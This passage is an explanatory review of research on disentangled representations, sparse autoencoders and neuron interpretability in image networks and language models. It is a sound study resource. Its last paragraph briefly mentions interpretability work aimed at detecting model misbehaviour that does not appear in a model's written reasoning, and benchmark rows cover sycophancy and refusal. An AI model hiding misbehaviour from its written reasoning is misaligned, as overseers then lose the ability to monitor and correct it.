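Locatello and colleagues also tested what happens when the labelled examples are biased, as in the example with the lamp and the closed blind. For instance, a classifier might learn to recognise shapes from pictures of only red objects, then be tested only on objects of other colours. Statisticians call this a covariate shift. The team picked a factor at random, held it constant in the training pictures, and let it take every other value in the test. They trained boosted decision trees on 10,000 codes, and repeated this ten times for each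 factor the trees had to predict.

Accuracy after the shift was higher for encoders with better disentanglement scores. It was lower than in an ordinary test, but the two ranges of accuracy overlapped considerably, and the classifiers did much better than guessing based on class frequencies. These results support the third step of the argument for reuse. However, decision trees test one coordinate at a time, so they probably benefit more from a factorised code than a linear classifier would.

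A separate test measured whether classifiers were fair, meaning that their predictions didn't depend on a sensitive factor unrelated to what they had to predict. More disentangled codes again tended to give fairer classifiers. The reconstruction error on pairs was as good an indicator of fairness as the disentanglement scores, so someone could choose a fairer model without labels for the sensitive factor.

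In the covariate-shift experiment, only the classifier was limited to red objects. Crucially, the encoder had already trained on pictures of objects in every colour.

### Squares on the right-hand side

In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) trained the whole autoencoder without certain combinations of factors, then tested whether it could reconstruct them. People can easily do something similar, such as recognising a red square after seeing blue squares and red circles.

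The easiest test with simple shapes divided the range of each of the five factors into three parts, giving 243 combinations, and left one of them out of training, small ellipses in one corner at certain angles. The harder test left out all squares on the right-hand side, although the model saw squares on the left and other shapes on the right. The hardest test left out everything on the right-hand side.

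All the models passed the easiest test and failed the other two, regardless of their disentanglement scores. Given a square on the right, the more entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while the more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape they had seen there. Results for the coloured room followed the same pattern. Montero and colleagues conclude that the models passed the easiest test because the missing pictures closely resembled others they had seen.

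No autoencoder had a perfectly disentangled code, so the team removed the encoder and gave the decoder the true factors. The decoder had a lower error than the complete autoencoders, but it still couldn't draw the missing combinations, such as a square on the right, because it had never learned to turn those factors into a picture.

Reconstruction may simply not give a network enough reason to combine factors. Montero and colleagues therefore trained another network to take two pictures and an instruction, such as "shape", and to redraw the first picture with the second one's shape. This produced some highly disentangled codes but the same failures:

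| Missing from training | Disentanglement score | Error in training | Error on the missing pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small set of combinations | 0.96 | 37 | 14 |
| A whole range of combinations | 0.71 | 50 | 346 |
| All values beyond a limit | 0.82 | 32 | 19,139 |

The errors are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better. The highest disentanglement score came in the only successful test, but that test was also the easiest, so the table isn't evidence that disentanglement helped. In the reconstruction tests, the team trained three versions of each model and reported the most disentangled one. That is a reasonable way to test disentanglement at its best, but with so few models, chance could affect the results more than in the studies with thousands.

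### Seventeen ways to train an encoder

In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021), Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues tested encoders instead of decoders. They trained more than 2,000 models with 17 approaches, including β-VAE, methods that learn from pairs, networks trained directly on labels, and networks pretrained on large collections of photographs. Every model had to predict a picture's true factors. For the disentangling methods, the team froze the encoder and trained a small network, the readout, to convert the encoder's code into the factors.

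The training set contained about 30% of the pictures in each dataset. The rest contained unfamiliar combinations, values between those in the training set, or values beyond them. The score was

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the factor)

where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. No approach succeeded on all the tests. The coloured room was a partial exception, since models often coped with new combinations and intermediate values there. Schott and colleagues suggest that this is because the floor, the walls and the object are always in roughly the same places, so a network can read each colour from a fixed spot. On photographs of a robot arm, it first has to find the arm.

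When a value was beyond the training range, models usually predicted one too close to the training average. In one test, the horizontal positions ran from 0 to 31 and the training pictures stopped at 24, so the average position in training was 12. A model that answers 20 for an object at 31 has covered only 8 of the 19 steps between that average and the true position. Different architectures made similar mistakes.

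The models usually still predicted the other factors accurately. For example, a model that predicted the wrong size for an unusually large heart could still predict its position. Schott and colleagues call the models "quite modular" for this reason. This helps reuse, because an unfamiliar value of one factor doesn't necessarily make predictions of the others inaccurate.

Among the disentangling methods, higher disentanglement scores correlated with better predictions (a correlation of 0.63), although the relationship varied between datasets and tests. These methods still did worse on unfamiliar data than networks trained directly on the labels. Someone who has labels for the factors and wants to predict them would therefore do better to train on the labels than to learn a disentangled code first.

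### Why a factorised code is not enough

The disentangling methods could have failed because of the encoder or the readout. To find out which, Schott and colleagues trained the readout on the true factors instead of a learned code. It scored at least 0.996 on every test, even for values beyond the training range and when they reversed the signs of the factors. The readout could therefore extrapolate when given the right code, which suggests that the encoder caused the failures.

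Disentanglement scores computed only on familiar pictures don't detect this weakness. Suppose an encoder for the imaginary room trains on pictures with the ball in places 0 to 6, and outputs (s, b, p) perfectly for all of them. Changing one factor changes one coordinate on average, and the disentanglement score is 1. But no training picture showed the ball in place 9, so the encoder never learned to connect that position with p = 9. If the ball moves there, one encoder might output p = 9 and another p = 4, though both had perfect scores on the training pictures.

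The theorems about image pairs don't solve this problem because, as Schott and colleagues point out, the theorems' guarantees apply only to the training distribution. An encoder can recover every factor in the training data and still behave quite differently on data outside that distribution.

Missing combinations can cause the same problem. If squares appear only on the left in training and hearts only on the right, an encoder may learn to recognise each shape from pixel patterns on that side. Its shape coordinate is correct for every picture it has seen, but it may not have learned to recognise squares everywhere in the image. In Kumar and colleagues' terms, a code can be factorised even though the computation that produces it is fractured.

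*Lost in Latent Space*, by Montero, Bowers and colleagues, distinguishes between an encoder that puts a new combination in the wrong part of the code and a decoder that can't draw it from the correct code. The decoder that failed even when given the true factors shows that the second problem can occur alone. This failure is consistent with the readout's success, because the readout only has to copy numbers, while the decoder has to turn them into a picture.

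The encoder's training explains the covariate-shift results. The classifier had seen only red objects, but the encoder had seen the other colours, so it could still give the shape coordinate the right value. A factorised code can therefore help with a new task whose examples lack some colours, but it can't make up for colours missing from the encoder's training. This favours training the encoder on unlabelled pictures that are as varied as possible and saving the labels for the final task.

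Factorisation may be necessary but not sufficient for combining familiar parts in new ways. Montero and colleagues suggest that a network may also need a mechanism to bind the parts while keeping them independent. They also mention the opposite possibility, that with rich enough training data a network may not need a disentangled code.

### Many tasks can produce a disentangled code

According to the argument for reuse, a disentangled representation leads to success at many tasks. Conversely, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2025) prove in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning* that a system that is good enough at many tasks must contain a disentangled representation. Their sense of "disentangled" allows the factors to lie along directions instead of individual coordinates.

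Suppose the true state of the world is a point x with two factors. The system receives a series of noisy observations of x, scrambled by an unknown function that loses no information. For each of several straight lines, it must report the correct probability that x lies on a given side.

These probabilities reveal distances. If the observations put x exactly on a line, the probability is 50%. The further away x seems to be, the closer the probability gets to 0 or 1. With noise of standard deviation σ and t observations, the distance is

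(σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(P)

where P is the probability and Φ⁻¹ converts it into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, let σ = 0.2 and t = 4, so that σ/√t = 0.1. If the probability that the first factor is above 0 is 84%, the best estimate of that factor is 0.1, because 84% corresponds to one standard deviation. If the probability that the second factor is above 0 is 50%, its best estimate is 0. The two answers locate the point at (0.1, 0). The lines can be slanted as long as they aren't parallel, since distances from two such lines also fix a point.

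In general, the system needs at least as many tasks as there are factors, and the lines (or their equivalents in higher dimensions) must together cover every direction. If both conditions hold, the internal state must contain the best estimate of x. If the network also computes its probabilities with the usual S-shaped output function, this estimate is approximately a linear function of the internal state, so a simple linear decoder can read it.

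Noise is essential to the proof. Without it, the correct probability is always 0 or 1, and the answers show which side of a line the point is on but not how far it is from the line. A network trained without noise didn't develop the same orderly representation of the two factors. Extra noise during training improved results on unfamiliar data, even though it made the training tasks harder.

To test the theory, Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks on tasks with two factors. They fitted a linear decoder to the networks' internal states, using three quarters of the square of possible points, and tested it on the remaining quarter. The median r² was 0.96, compared with 0.97 when the decoder was trained on all four quarters. With more factors, the networks did badly when there were fewer tasks than factors and much better when there were at least as many tasks as factors.

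This is strong evidence that training on many tasks can make a code reusable. But only the decoder was trained without the missing quarter, as with the classifier trained only on red objects. The network was trained on the whole square, so the experiment doesn't show that training on many tasks would solve the problems that Schott and colleagues found.

The networks also do not meet the stricter definitions of disentanglement. Vafidis and colleagues call a code disentangled if its factors lie along roughly perpendicular directions. Recurrent networks learned such codes when there were many more tasks than factors. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, learned them once there were at least as many tasks as factors. But individual neurons in both kinds of network responded to both factors, so a change in one factor can alter many coordinates. Vafidis and colleagues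 argue that scores based on individual neurons may miss the structure that makes such a network generalise well.

The theorem's tasks also don't determine which properties should have their own coordinates, because lines in random directions fit the sum and difference of the two original factors as well as they fit the factors themselves. Tasks that each depend on only a few factors can determine this. According to Vafidis and colleagues, a 2023 proof by Lachapelle and colleagues shows that training on such tasks can produce disentangled codes if the training also penalises the part of the network that solves each task for using many coordinates.

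## Language models: sparse activations and sparse changes

In the networks that Vafidis and colleagues trained, factors lay along directions that ran across many neurons. Language model researchers usually assume the same of their models, but they have no list of true factors to check against.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer it has a list of numbers for every token, often a few thousand of them. These numbers are its activations, and they are a representation of the text. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept in the text adds its own fixed direction to the list. If x is the list of activations and c records how strongly each concept is present, then

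x = Ac

where each column of the matrix A is the direction for one concept. Translating a word from English into French, for example, should shift the activations in the same direction whether the word is "nurse" or "spoon".

Researchers test such directions by steering: they add a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model writes and see how the text changes. In their position paper on interpretability, Joshi and colleagues cite work in which steering made a model refuse requests. They also cite cases where a direction predicted a concept accurately but steering along it didn't reliably change the model's behaviour. The hypothesis therefore seems to be a useful approximation that works better for some concepts than others.

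### More features than neurons

Each layer of a language model contains neurons. A neuron computes one number, multiplies its own fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the activations. The AI company Anthropic (2023) described many neurons as polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs rather than to a single concept. In the image network Inception v1, for example, one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

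The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. ("Feature" here means a concept that the network represents.) Three features can share two neurons like this:

feature 1: (1, 0)

feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)

feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron takes part in all three features, so it looks polysemantic. We read a feature by multiplying the activations by its direction, number by number, and adding up the results. If only feature 2 is present, the three readings are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and ignoring the negative ones gives the right answer. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which identifies the right features but at half their strength. If all three are present, the directions cancel out and the activations are zero, the same as when no features are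 present.

Superposition is therefore practical only when few features are present at once. This is plausible for text, since a sentence about picture frames is unrelated to most of the features a language model represents.

### Unpacking the activations

A sparse autoencoder tries to give each of these overlapping features its own coordinate. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the usual design. For activations x, the code h and the reconstruction x̂ are

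h = σ(W(x − b))

x̂ = Dh + b

Each column of D is the direction for one feature, and together the columns form a dictionary. W is the encoder's matrix and b is an offset. The code has many more coordinates than x, but in the most popular version σ keeps only the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts W, D and b to minimise ‖x − x̂‖², averaged over many tokens. Like sparse coding, other versions penalise the size of the code instead of fixing k.

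A sparse autoencoder differs from sparse coding mainly in speed. Sparse coding searches for the best code for each input separately, while a sparse autoencoder computes the code in one step and so can process billions of tokens. It is also less accurate. Its encoder is little more than a single matrix, and as Nelson and colleagues point out, it may be too simple to find the codes that a search would find, even if the dictionary is right.

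A sparse autoencoder's objective limits the number of non-zero coordinates in the code for each text, but it doesn't compare two texts. Suppose the autoencoder has one feature for pink and another for grey. Changing a frame from pink to grey turns the first off and the second on, so one change in the world alters two coordinates. If the code instead had a single colour coordinate, at +1 for pink and −1 for grey, only that coordinate would change. Both codes have exactly one non-zero coordinate for the colour of any given frame, so the limit doesn't favour either of them.

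Most sparse autoencoders couldn't use the single coordinate anyway, because they don't allow negative values. Nelson and colleagues report that trained dictionaries therefore often contain both a direction d and another close to −d. Any factor that varies in both directions along a line then takes up two coordinates. They remove the need for these duplicates with a version of σ that keeps the k coordinates with the largest absolute values and lets them be negative. Other researchers proposed this version.

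Separate coordinates for pink and grey aren't necessarily a defect, because if a model represents ten colours in ten unrelated directions, a linear decoder can't reproduce them all from a single coordinate. Changing the colour then always turns one coordinate off and another on, as in the code with one coordinate for each state of the imaginary room.

Combined features are more worrying. A single feature for "pink round frame" uses one non-zero coordinate, while separate features for the colour, shape and object use three, so the combined feature leaves more of the k non-zero coordinates for the rest of the sentence. Swapping pink for grey changes two coordinates either way, so counting changes can't distinguish the two representations, although only the separate features are factorised. The size of the dictionary limits how many combinations can have their own feature, because combinations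 multiply as quickly as the states of the imaginary room. A large enough dictionary could still hold the most common ones.

### Two runs, two sets of features

Training the same sparse autoencoder on the same activations with different random seeds is likely to produce different features. Nelson and colleagues call this common empirical folklore and cite studies in which the dictionaries, the codes or both changed from run to run. Locatello and colleagues ran into the same problem with their 12,000 autoencoders. If a feature for flattery appears in one run but not the next, it is unclear what we learned about the language model from the first run.

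Researchers often check for stability by comparing dictionaries, but this isn't enough. Suppose two runs agree on three directions in a plane: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.71, 0.71). The activations (2, 1) are equal to

2d₁ + d₂

and also to

d₁ + 1.41d₃

Both codes reconstruct the activations exactly, and each has two non-zero coordinates. One encoder could activate features 1 and 2 for this text while another activates features 1 and 3.

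Nelson and colleagues prove a general version. For some dictionaries, every sufficiently accurate continuous encoder that uses all the features has an alternative that reconstructs the data just as accurately but turns on different features for some share of the inputs. A perfectly consistent dictionary therefore doesn't guarantee consistent codes. The proof shows that such dictionaries exist, not that every trained dictionary is one of them, so we still need to know which dictionaries avoid this problem.

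A classic answer is the restricted isometry property, which requires that

(1 − δ)‖h‖² ≤ ‖Dh‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖h‖²

for every sufficiently sparse h and some small δ. In words, the decoder must roughly preserve the length of every sparse code. The three-direction dictionary fails badly. The difference between its two codes is (1, 1, −1.41), which has length 2, but the decoder turns it into zero. If the decoder roughly preserved the length of such differences, two different codes could never give the same reconstruction.

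Checking this property for every combination of features is impractical, because 1,000 features with 10 active at a time give about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations. Nelson and colleagues therefore require it only for combinations that arise when two codes from the actual data are put side by side. They also assume that, for any feature, two randomly chosen inputs sometimes have that feature and no other in common, which is very close to an assumption in the theorem about image pairs. They prove that the codes are nearly identifiable under these conditions if reconstruction is good. They built two versions of a sparse autoencoder based on this approach, and both reconstructed activations more accurately than the standard design and were more stable between runs.

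This is only statistical identifiability, so the runs could agree on the wrong concepts. But a method whose runs disagree can't reliably recover the true concepts, so it makes sense to test consistency first, especially since the test doesn't require knowing them.

### What a sparse code is evidence for

Joshi and colleagues have a broader complaint about how researchers interpret such features. They sort claims about a language model into three levels, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causes. The refusal of harmful requests is their example:

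1. An association: certain activations occur when the model refuses.
2. The effect of an intervention: changing those activations changes how often the model refuses.
3. A counterfactual: on a particular prompt where the model complied, a particular change to the activations would have made it refuse.

Evidence for one level doesn't establish the next. A sparse autoencoder with good reconstruction provides evidence only for the first level, because other sparse descriptions might fit the training data equally well. A written description of a feature is also first-level evidence if it only predicts which texts activate the feature. Joshi and colleagues cite a finding that such descriptions can score high even for random structure, so a feature with a convincing label may have nothing to do with what the model learned.

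Disentanglement is a stronger property than either sparsity or good reconstruction, so the objection applies to disentanglement too. A code that is sparse, accurate and easy to label could still contain the "pink round frame" feature. Testing whether the code is disentangled would require changing only the colour, in the text or in the code, and checking what else changes. Even a successful steering experiment is only half of this test if it measures the intended effect but not the side effects.

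### Encoding the difference between two texts

The sparse shift autoencoder starts from a comparison of two texts. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two descriptions of spectacles, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". Each involves five concepts: a descriptive adjective, a colour, a shape, a texture and an object. The adjective, colour and texture change between the two texts, while the shape and object stay the same.

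An ordinary sparse autoencoder with one feature for each word would change six coordinates here, turning off "pretty", "pink" and "matte" and turning on "ugly", "grey" and "metallic". The new method aims for three. It subtracts the activations of the first text from those of the second and encodes only the difference, δx. A linear encoder r turns δx into a short list of concept changes, and a linear decoder q turns the list back into a difference in activations. (Both also include constant offsets.) Training looks for the r and q that solve

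minimise E ‖δx − q(r(δx))‖²

subject to E ‖r(δx)‖₀ ≤ β

Here ‖·‖₀ is the number of non-zero entries and β is a limit that the researcher sets. Each entry of r(δx) is the change in one concept, so the constraint limits the average number of concepts that change between the two texts. Whitney proposed the same count for video frames. The count provides no gradient for training, so in practice Joshi and colleagues replace it with the sum of absolute values. They also normalise the values because the sum depends on their units.

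Subtracting a pair's activations also reduces the number of concepts to recover. A language model may represent far more concepts than it has activations, in which case no linear encoder can recover them all. But concepts that don't change within any pair cancel out of the difference. The encoder only has to recover the ones that vary, and a few thousand activations can represent many of those.

### When the concepts are recoverable

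With the right settings, the method provably recovers each varying concept in its own coordinate, apart from order and scale. The proof relies on these assumptions:

1. The linear representation hypothesis holds, so δx = Aδc, where δc lists the changes in the concepts.
2. Different combinations of changes in the varying concepts produce different changes in the activations.
3. The changes in the data together cover every direction in the space of varying concepts.
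4. For any two varying concepts, some pairs of texts change the first and leave the second alone.
5. The sizes of the changes vary continuously.

The fourth assumption is fairly mild. It rules out data in which a frame's colour never changes without its texture, but it allows pairs in which every concept but one changes. The number of changes can also differ between pairs, and the concepts don't have to be independent, whereas the image-pair theorem of Locatello and colleagues required them to be.

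The fifth looks like a technicality, but the proof depends on it. Imagine that the adjective and the colour are the only varying concepts and that each always changes by exactly 1 or −1. In a share c of the pairs both change, and in the rest only one does. Separate coordinates then average 1 + c changes. Now rotate them by 45 degrees, as in the imaginary room. If both concepts change, one of the rotated coordinates changes by 1.41 and the other by 0, because the sum or the difference of the two changes is always zero. If only one concept changes, both rotated coordinates do. The average is

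c + 2(1 − c) = 2 − c

If more than half of the pairs change both concepts, the mixed code has fewer changes than the true one. When the sizes of the changes vary continuously, an exact cancellation has probability zero, so the mixed code averages 2 changes and the true code has fewer. Words, however, tend to change in discrete steps, such as from "pink" to "grey" or from English to French. A language model might still represent the same step with different strengths in different sentences, which would bring the data closer to the assumption of continuous variation.

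The proof has two steps. First, the true concepts satisfy the constraint and allow perfect reconstruction, so the best solution must also reconstruct perfectly. Under the first three assumptions, its code can then differ from the true changes only by an invertible linear mixture. Second, the constraint rules out any mixture in which a coordinate depends on more than one concept. Because the mixture is invertible, each coordinate can be paired with a different concept that it depends on, and it changes at least as often as that concept. If it also depends on a second concept, it changes more often, because the second concept sometimes changes while the first stays fixed. Any such mixing therefore raises the average number of changes above the true average, which violates the constraint if β equals the true average.

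That last condition is hard to meet with real text, since no one knows how many concepts change on average between two sentences. The theorem also requires the code to have exactly as many coordinates as there are varying concepts, and each concept to be a single number, so that all the shades from pink to grey lie along one line. If a model represents ten colours in ten directions, "colour" counts as several concepts, and a change from one colour to another is again more than one change.

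When the method succeeds, each column of the decoder is a steering vector. Adding the column for language to the activations of any text should change the language but not the other concepts.

### Correlations with the labels

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. Their main score is the mean correlation coefficient, which researchers also used for image pairs and which is measured here between coordinates and labelled concepts. A perfect code scores 1. They compared the new method with GemmaScope, a public set of ordinary sparse autoencoders trained on a lot of text, and with linear probes, which are trained on labelled examples to detect a concept.

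| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe (has labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that change language | 0.912 | 0.861 | 0.879 |
| Two concepts, both may change | 0.890 | 0.839 | 0.856 |
| Two correlated concepts, one changes at a time | 0.905 | 0.576 | 0.775 |
| TruthfulQA (true and false answers) | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.776 |
| Sycophancy (flattering the user) | 0.707 | 0.634 | 1.000 |
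| Refusal | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.900 |
| Bias in Bios (gender and profession in biographies) | 0.823 | 0.739 | 0.973 |

The first three rows use simple word lists the team compiled, and the third is the most informative. If two concepts usually occur together, a code for single texts can use one fewer coordinate by merging them. But when only one of the concepts changes within a pair of texts, the merged code needs more coordinates to represent the change. The amount of training data doesn't seem to explain the gap, because three ordinary sparse autoencoders that the team trained from scratch scored between 0.50 and 0.55 on the same data.

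The last four rows are real datasets, and there the advantage mostly shrinks. On refusal it is 0.011, well within the variation between runs. On the biographies it is larger, but the new method's own scores had a spread of about 0.2. The probe beat it on all four, narrowly for true and false answers and by a wide margin for flattery and refusal. That's no surprise, since the probe has the labels, but it means that someone who has labels for one of these concepts should probably use them. (The puzzle is why the probe lost on the word lists.)

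Methods with better correlations generally steered better too. In one test, the team learned an English-to-French direction from words for occupations and then applied it to words for household objects. The new method's direction transferred well, while those from ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines. In another test, Gemma continued prompts about people in male-dominated jobs, such as the CEO of a technology startup. The new method's gender direction produced female pronouns at a lower steering strength than GemmaScope's did.

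When the code had more coordinates than there were varying concepts, the correlations fell substantially but steering became more accurate, so better recovery of the concepts does not always mean better steering. Steering may only need some coordinate to have the right direction, even if the code as a whole no longer has one coordinate for each concept.

Joshi and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, don't claim that their method is better than ordinary sparse autoencoders in general, and leave large-scale tests for later. They say that any two texts from a dataset can form a pair, which would make pairs very easy to collect. But their experiments used benchmarks with deliberately contrasting pairs, and two random sentences from an encyclopedia might differ in nearly every concept. The theorem covers some very dense changes, but Locatello and colleagues found in practice that image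 pairs became less useful as more factors changed, and the same could easily happen with text.

### Are the neurons clean already?

Ordinary sparse autoencoders and sparse shift autoencoders are both based on the assumption that a language model's own coordinates mix too many concepts to be interpretable. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this assumption is mostly wrong. Cammarata helped find the original evidence for superposition, so the essay is partly a retraction.

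That evidence came from the image network with the cat-and-car neuron. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to be spread over several unrelated dog neurons, and they thought the network stored it in a combination that later neurons could use. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer used to be easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% are when the network has a more modern architecture and the same size and training data. Superposition also suggests that smaller networks should combine more unrelated things. In versions that differed in size by a factor of 300, the neurons of smaller networks instead covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

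For language models, the essay relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. About 90% of the poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Older studies found far fewer interpretable neurons. In a small model that Anthropic examined in 2023, the typical neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Those studies used different models and weaker tools, so their results don't directly contradict the audits.

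The 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. One neuron detected the letters "iy" early in training, then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as natural growth, but a stricter judge might count two or three jobs. Cammarata warns against taking the number too precisely and notes that it also depends on how one treats weak activations.

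In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), from the same company, report firmer tests. For each input to another Qwen model, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they were studying, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is fairly easy because most random text has nothing to do with the neuron. In a harder test, they removed the neuron and used its description to simulate it token by token, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

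Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for a question about password-cracking software and for another about the Gospels. Although the topics seem unrelated, the neuron adds the name "John" in both cases, once for the program John the Ripper and once for the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

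The qualification "at the same time" matters because the soup-can code that swaps position and label angle at nightfall would also pass, although it isn't factorised. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have either a single role or one role that matters far more than the others, which is more relevant to factorisation. Shone and Dunlap found that most facts depend on many neurons, although these generally represent concepts related to the fact. So a neuron can have a clear meaning without being the only place where that meaning is stored.

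Sparse autoencoders may not even have an advantage in sparsity. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's neurons are as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder's, and they used the neurons directly to trace how a model arrives at an answer.

Even a small share of a large model's neurons can be a large number, though. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply to Goodfire by inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the rise in prediction error within 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This doesn't test whether each neuron has one function, which inneratom-ai plans to study separately. But the number matters for anyone who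 hopes to read the whole code, because Ross and colleagues' participants already struggled with ten sliders.

It also doesn't settle whether changes are sparse. If 286,000 neurons are active for one token, replacing "pink" with "grey" could in principle alter up to twice that number. The figure is probably far lower, because most of the sentence stays the same, but neither the number of active neurons nor the clarity of their meanings determines it. Measuring it would require running pairs of texts, like the two about spectacle frames, through the model and counting the neurons that change.

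Neurons are at least useful as they are. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their descriptions and effects, without training anything. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As with the sparse shift autoencoder, detection was usually better where labels were available. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did.

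Knowing what each part of a model means would still not explain how the whole model works. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models into interpretable components and describe how these work together. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the team was now concentrating instead on work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning. Some of the team's new tools translate activations directly into ordinary sentences, which a person can read without knowing what any single coordinate means, although Lindsey doesn't yet consider such tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.
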